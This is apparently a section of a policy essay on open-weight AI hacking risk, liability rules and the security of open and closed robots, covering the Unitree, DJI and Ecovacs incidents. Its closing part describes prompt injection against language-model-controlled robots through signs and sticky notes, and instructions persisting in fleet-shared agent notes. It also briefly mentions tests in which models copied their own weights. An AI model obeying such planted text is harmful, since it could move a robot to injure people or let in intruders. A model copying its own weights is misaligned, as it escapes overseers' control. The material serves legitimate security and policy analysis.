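How much a new model adds to what attackers can do depends heavily on what they could use instead. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which, like the Toronto network, had no defenders. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such attacks, had reached step 11. The leading American models, all closed, averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off their safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. K3 made nothing possible that those models couldn't already do, but an attacker whom the closed companies would have blocked could get six steps further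 with it than with GLM-5.2.

Small improvements in open models can also add up. If each model is only slightly better at hacking than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, even though the releases together changed a lot. UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders can use this delay to find and fix flaws before everyone has a similar model. Four months may be enough for a company that updates automatically, but not for a hospital with old equipment that nobody maintains.

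According to Semafor, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk," though he suggested that all powerful models should undergo safety tests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

Open weights also help defenders. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Nobody needs permission to run an open model, whereas defenders needed it to use Anthropic's Mythos. A hospital can also use an open model without sending its code to an outside company.

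Open weights also help researchers. A downloaded model stays the same throughout an experiment, whereas a company may change a hosted one partway through. Researchers also generally need the weights to study how a model works inside, and the tests in which models copied their own weights required open ones. UK AISI says open weights also increase transparency and let many people look for a model's faults. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford University's AI institute HAI, adds that they promote competition and distribute power. Atkinson accepts many of the research benefits but sees little evidence that open models have weakened the largest companies.

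### Removing hacking from a model's training

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes controlling particular dangerous abilities instead of whole models. Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming.

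Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills removed only about a sixth of its improvement over the earlier K3 on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The cuts did move K3.1 Pro from above a rival open model to below it. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This rule applies the marginal-risk argument and shares its weakness. Whenever a competitor publishes a model that is better at hacking, the rule allows Moonshot to publish one nearly as good.

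Leaving material out of training is probably harder to undo than a refusal, because someone has to train the model on the missing material. But an attacker may be able to supply that knowledge while the model is running. The Toronto worm did well against flaws that were not in its model's training data, once it had public information about them. A model that programs well can do much of the remaining work of an attack, and Moonshot deliberately kept that ability because its customers want it.

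### Who should pay for the harm?

If someone builds a worm on a published model, the victims may want to sue the model's developer as well as the attacker. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the liability rule should not depend on whether a model is open. Choi traces the idea that open-source developers deserve special protection to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. Someone who gives away code or a model still has to take reasonable care.

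Atkinson also wants the same standards for open and closed models, with a narrow exception for scientific research. To qualify, a developer would have to be a nonprofit whose main purpose is research, forbid commercial use, and give access only to verified researchers. Others could ask a democratic body for an exemption. Restricting access to verified researchers would prevent much of the misuse, but the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, and a hospital that wanted to check its own software couldn't use it.

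Even without a special exception, suing over a worm would be difficult. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused their losses. The developer could reply that someone else had removed the model's refusals, or that the attacker would otherwise have used a different model. The second reply is the marginal-risk argument, which gets stronger as more open models become available. The victims might also be unable to tell which model the worm had used, or to collect money from a company in another country.

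The threat of liability could still influence what developers do before they publish. A court deciding what reasonable care requires might look at what other developers had done. Moonshot's cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score on its hacking test by 9.5 percentage points, yet Constantin reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that made no such cuts would have trouble arguing that they would have ruined its product.

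## Robots: openness in machines that can move

The maker of a robot may be easier to sue than the developer of a model, because a robot can injure someone directly. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) saw this legal risk as a threat to innovation. Calo extended Zittrain's idea of generativity to robots and asked whether manufacturers would dare to let strangers program their machines.

In Calo's account, a robot combines sensors, a processor and actuators, which are parts such as motors and grippers that act on the physical world. A closed robot, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has one set function, runs only its maker's software and has hardware its owner cannot change. An open robot has no fixed purpose, runs other people's programs and accepts new parts.

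Calo argues that open robots will improve faster than closed ones, but that their makers can expect lawsuits over what other people's software does, because the harm is physical. Without protection from such suits, he argues, makers will close their robots. He therefore wanted Congress to shield the makers of open robots from suits over what consumers do with them, much as it shields gun manufacturers and websites.

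### Do open robots improve faster?

At first, Sony's robot dog AIBO could run only two programs, both written by Sony. According to Calo's *The Need to Be Open*, owners hacked it to do more and traded their code until Sony sued them for copyright infringement. After a backlash, Sony released tools for programming the dog, and schools and robot competitions went on using it. When people hacked the Roomba, iRobot responded by selling a version for experiments.

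These cases show that outsiders want to program robots and find new uses for them, but not that open robots outsell closed ones. The closed Roomba was the main reason iRobot had sold more than five million home robots by 2011.

Better evidence comes from Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which reports that general language models hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. The owner of a robot that accepts outside software can try such a model immediately, while the owner of a closed robot has to wait for the manufacturer to provide one.

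### Who pays when a robot hurts someone?

A student whose term paper is lost by Microsoft Word would not expect to win a lawsuit against Microsoft. American courts limited such claims through the economic loss doctrine, under which a customer who suffers no physical harm can usually recover only what the contract allows. Calo thinks this helped the PC industry grow, but the doctrine does not limit claims for physical injuries. After a fatal plane crash, victims sued over a faulty navigation chart. Others have sued over radiation machines and the computers that control cars' fuel systems.

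Each of those products had one task, so a court could tell what it was supposed to do. An open robot is harder to judge. When a Roomba's owner dressed it as a frog and sent it across a busy road, iRobot could argue that this was misuse, but no use of a general-purpose robot is clearly improper. The hardware, the operating system and the app may also have different makers, and a victim will probably sue whichever has the most money.

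When Calo wrote, no court had ruled on an injury caused by a general-purpose robot. His second premise was therefore a prediction, though the earlier cases made it reasonable.

The third premise is weaker. While Calo was still asking for immunity, he reported that iRobot had shown a robot designed to run other companies' apps and that the open model was gaining momentum, so the threat of lawsuits had evidently not stopped everyone. Sony restricted AIBO because of copyright, and Calo concedes in *Will Robots Be 'Generative'?* that fears about security might also lead makers to lock their robots down.

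### How a robot differs from a PC

After an attack on a PC, the owner can erase the disk and restore a backup. The restore button on Zittrain's Red/Green PC would clean a robot's software, but it couldn't undo injuries the robot had already caused, such as a broken foot.

In *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (2009), Denning, Matuszek and colleagues point out that a robot's actuators limit what an attacker can do with it. The toy humanoid they tested at the University of Washington, the RoboSapien V2, could pick up a set of keys but not open a door or light a match, whoever was controlling it. The G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, is much heavier, at about 90 pounds.

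A maker can limit the damage from attacks, even ones nobody has foreseen, by building a weaker robot. Calo mentions a robot designed to work beside people that a child could beat at arm wrestling. But a robot that weak couldn't help lift a patient out of bed.

Software limits are less dependable. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an attacker with full control of a G1 could switch off its collision detection. McIlroy's reasoning about levels implies that a limit on speed or force is safer in a separate controller that the main computer can't rewrite.

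Updating a robot to fix a security flaw also takes more care than updating a PC, because a two-legged robot that restarts while standing may fall on someone. An update might also change how fast a robot stops or how hard it grips, so the maker has to test it on moving machines while the flaw stays open. Skipping the tests could be worse, because a faulty update like CrowdStrike's might make thousands of robots fail while moving.

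Finally, many robots receive commands from their owners' phones through a single service run by the manufacturer. A flaw in that service can expose the whole fleet even if no robot infects another.

### One account and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Early in 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner communicated with DJI's servers, because he wanted to steer it with a video game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that the credentials for his own vacuum also gave him access to the camera feeds, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries.

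The servers checked that Azdoufal was a customer but not which robot was his. DroneXL (2026) reports that his program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. Some came from DJI's home power stations, which used the same service. Encryption didn't stop him because it protected messages on their way to the server, and he was reading them after they arrived.

The shared service also let DJI fix the fault quickly, without owners having to do anything. The first update, on February 8, missed some of the servers, and a second on February 10 completed the repair. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes the activity mainly to researchers' tests and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

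Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) reports that in 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities, shouted slurs through the speakers and chased pets with them. Ecovacs protected the robots with a PIN, but only the phone app checked it, not the server or the robot.

### Can an attack pass from robot to robot?

Denning and colleagues bought three household robots in 2008 and found that two, the Rovio and the Spykee, could send login details and video unencrypted. The Rovio, a camera on wheels, streamed its video to anyone who could reach it over the network, even if its owner had set a password.

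The researchers then had a RoboSapien hold up a set of keys while a Rovio photographed them, and judged the photographs clear enough for someone to cut copies. Neither robot could have done this alone, so although buying different brands can limit a worm's spread, it may also give an attacker a more useful set of abilities. But no infection passed between the robots. The researchers controlled both, and they needed an infrared repeater in the room to command the RoboSapien.

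In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four Unitree robot models, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots accept Bluetooth connections so that owners can set up Wi-Fi. The robots relied on built-in encryption keys, which Makris had already published, and anyone in range with the keys could take full control. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could find and compromise others nearby "without user intervention."

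The published demonstration only restarts a robot. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists the attack as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with a worm, although the rating is not a test result. According to the record, all Unitree models use software derived from the same code, so they form a software monoculture despite having quite different bodies.

According to Paganini, Olivier Laflamme took full control of a G1 over Bluetooth in August 2026, then tested an attack from one robot on another in the same room. He exploited an overflow, and although the G1 randomized its memory addresses, a second flaw let him find the address he needed.

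The attack also required a secret key for each robot. Unitree's cloud service unlocked that key for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. In July, Unitree added the check, which stopped people from getting the keys to strangers' robots this way. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that owners could still get the keys to their own robots through their accounts. It also reports that when Laflamme published on August 27, nobody had confirmed a software release that fixed the remaining flaws.

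| Case | What people did | Evidence of spread between robots |
|---|---|---|
| Washington study, 2009 | Used one robot to photograph keys held by another | None |
| Ecovacs, 2024 | Took over vacuums in several cities | None reported |
| Unitree, September 2025 | Took control of a robot and restarted it | Claimed, but not part of the published demonstration |
| DJI, February 2026 | Reached nearly 7,000 vacuums from one account | None, and the flaw didn't require any |
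| Unitree, August 2026 | Took full control of a G1 | One step, tested with two robots |

Laflamme's test is good evidence that an attack can pass between robots, but not that an outbreak would grow. Bluetooth has a short range, so growth depends on how many robots are near one another and how often they move. Suppose 10,000 robots work at 1,000 sites, with ten at each. A Bluetooth worm might infect all ten at the first site, but it can reach another site only if a robot carries it there. If 2% of infected robots visit another site before someone cleans them, each infected site infects 0.2 others on average, and the average outbreak infects 12 or 13 robots in total. An outbreak would grow only if more than 10% made such visits. By contrast, a flaw like DJI's would expose all 10,000 robots at once.

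### Immunity and the incentive to secure a robot

All of these attacks used connections and servers that the makers had provided, not third-party apps. The Romo, like the Roomba, is a closed robot with one task. Closing robots to outside code would not have stopped any of these attacks.

Closed systems can be harder to defend. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. He told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Calo had similarly suggested that outsiders could more easily check open-source robot software for flaws.

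The immunity Calo proposes would cover what consumers do with a robot, so a narrow version would leave Unitree and DJI responsible for their own mistakes. Responsibility is harder to assign when an app causes harm that a better-designed robot would have prevented. Calo says that someone who downloads "a dodgy app" for a drone should not be able to sue the drone's maker. This immunity would give the maker less reason to sandbox apps or keep them from interfering with collision checks. Congress could reduce this problem by granting immunity only to makers who set safety limits that apps cannot change and who promptly fix known flaws.

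Calo also considered insurance for individual robots, with premiums based on how much harm each could do. That would give buyers a reason to choose a weaker or better-protected machine, though insurers would need accident records to set the price.

So far, the pressure to fix these flaws has come mostly from researchers and publicity. Unitree stopped answering Makris and Finisterre in July 2025, but a year later it worked closely with Laflamme and paid him $5,000, about a quarter of the price of a G1. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI paid Azdoufal $30,000. DJI had promised Finisterre the same amount in 2017 for finding a different flaw, then threatened him with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Morris was convicted.

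Regulators are starting to add security requirements. Malwarebytes notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require connected products to be secure by design from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million. Britain has banned default passwords on smart devices since April 2024. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, also added cybersecurity requirements. But certified products can still have security flaws. DJI's statement about the Romo flaw lists three security certifications that the vacuum already held. The fault was in the company's servers, which a test of the vacuum alone could miss.

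### When text can move a robot

A robot controlled by a general language model is open to text as well as network connections. Such models are improving quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but in the laundry task, none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

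Real robots are harder to control. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which models operated two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

One XDOF task is to follow instructions written on a red sticky note. This is useful because people leave notes for whoever is cleaning the kitchen, but a visitor can leave one too, which makes prompt injection possible.

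Researchers have used text to misdirect robots. In 2024, a University of Pennsylvania team induced harmful actions in three systems controlled by language models: a Unitree robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving system. In those tests, the attacker was the person giving the robot its orders. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins misdirected robots with signs placed in view of their cameras. Most of their tests used simulated drones and driverless cars, but they also redirected a small real vehicle. The sign method is closer to prompt injection because the attacker needs no access to the robot.

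In Anthropic's robot tests, models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot. Such a controller is a natural place for safety limits. It could block an arm from swinging near a person's head, even if something the model read led it to command that movement. Such limits would help less against a gentle movement with a harmful purpose, such as unlocking the front door for a burglar.

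*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot as a tool. It also notes that these agents are slow to issue commands. The delay gives people nearby more time to step in, but a single movement may be enough to do damage.

A misleading sign affects only the robots that see it, unless its text gets into something that other robots read. In Artificial Analysis' test, each new attempt started with a copy of the notes the model had saved during practice. If a company shared such notes across its fleet, a robot in one kitchen might save a stranger's instructions, and robots elsewhere might follow them. AgentWorm persisted in a similar way. This is still hypothetical for robots, but keeping each customer's notes separate would be a sensible precaution, although robots would then learn less from one another.

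### Bill Joy's warning

In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy had written much of Berkeley's version of Unix, the system that the Morris worm attacked. He thought runaway copying on a computer network could at worst disable machines or bring down the network. He worried more about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines because they might one day copy themselves in the physical world, where "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work.

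The robots in these cases copy only software. A compromised G1 may be able to infect another G1, but it can't build one, because that would take motors, chips and batteries from many factories. N in the growth equation therefore can't exceed the number of vulnerable robots that people have built and switched on. Joy's fear of physical damage doesn't depend on robots that reproduce, because a worm that copies only software could still injure people if it reached machines strong enough to hurt them.
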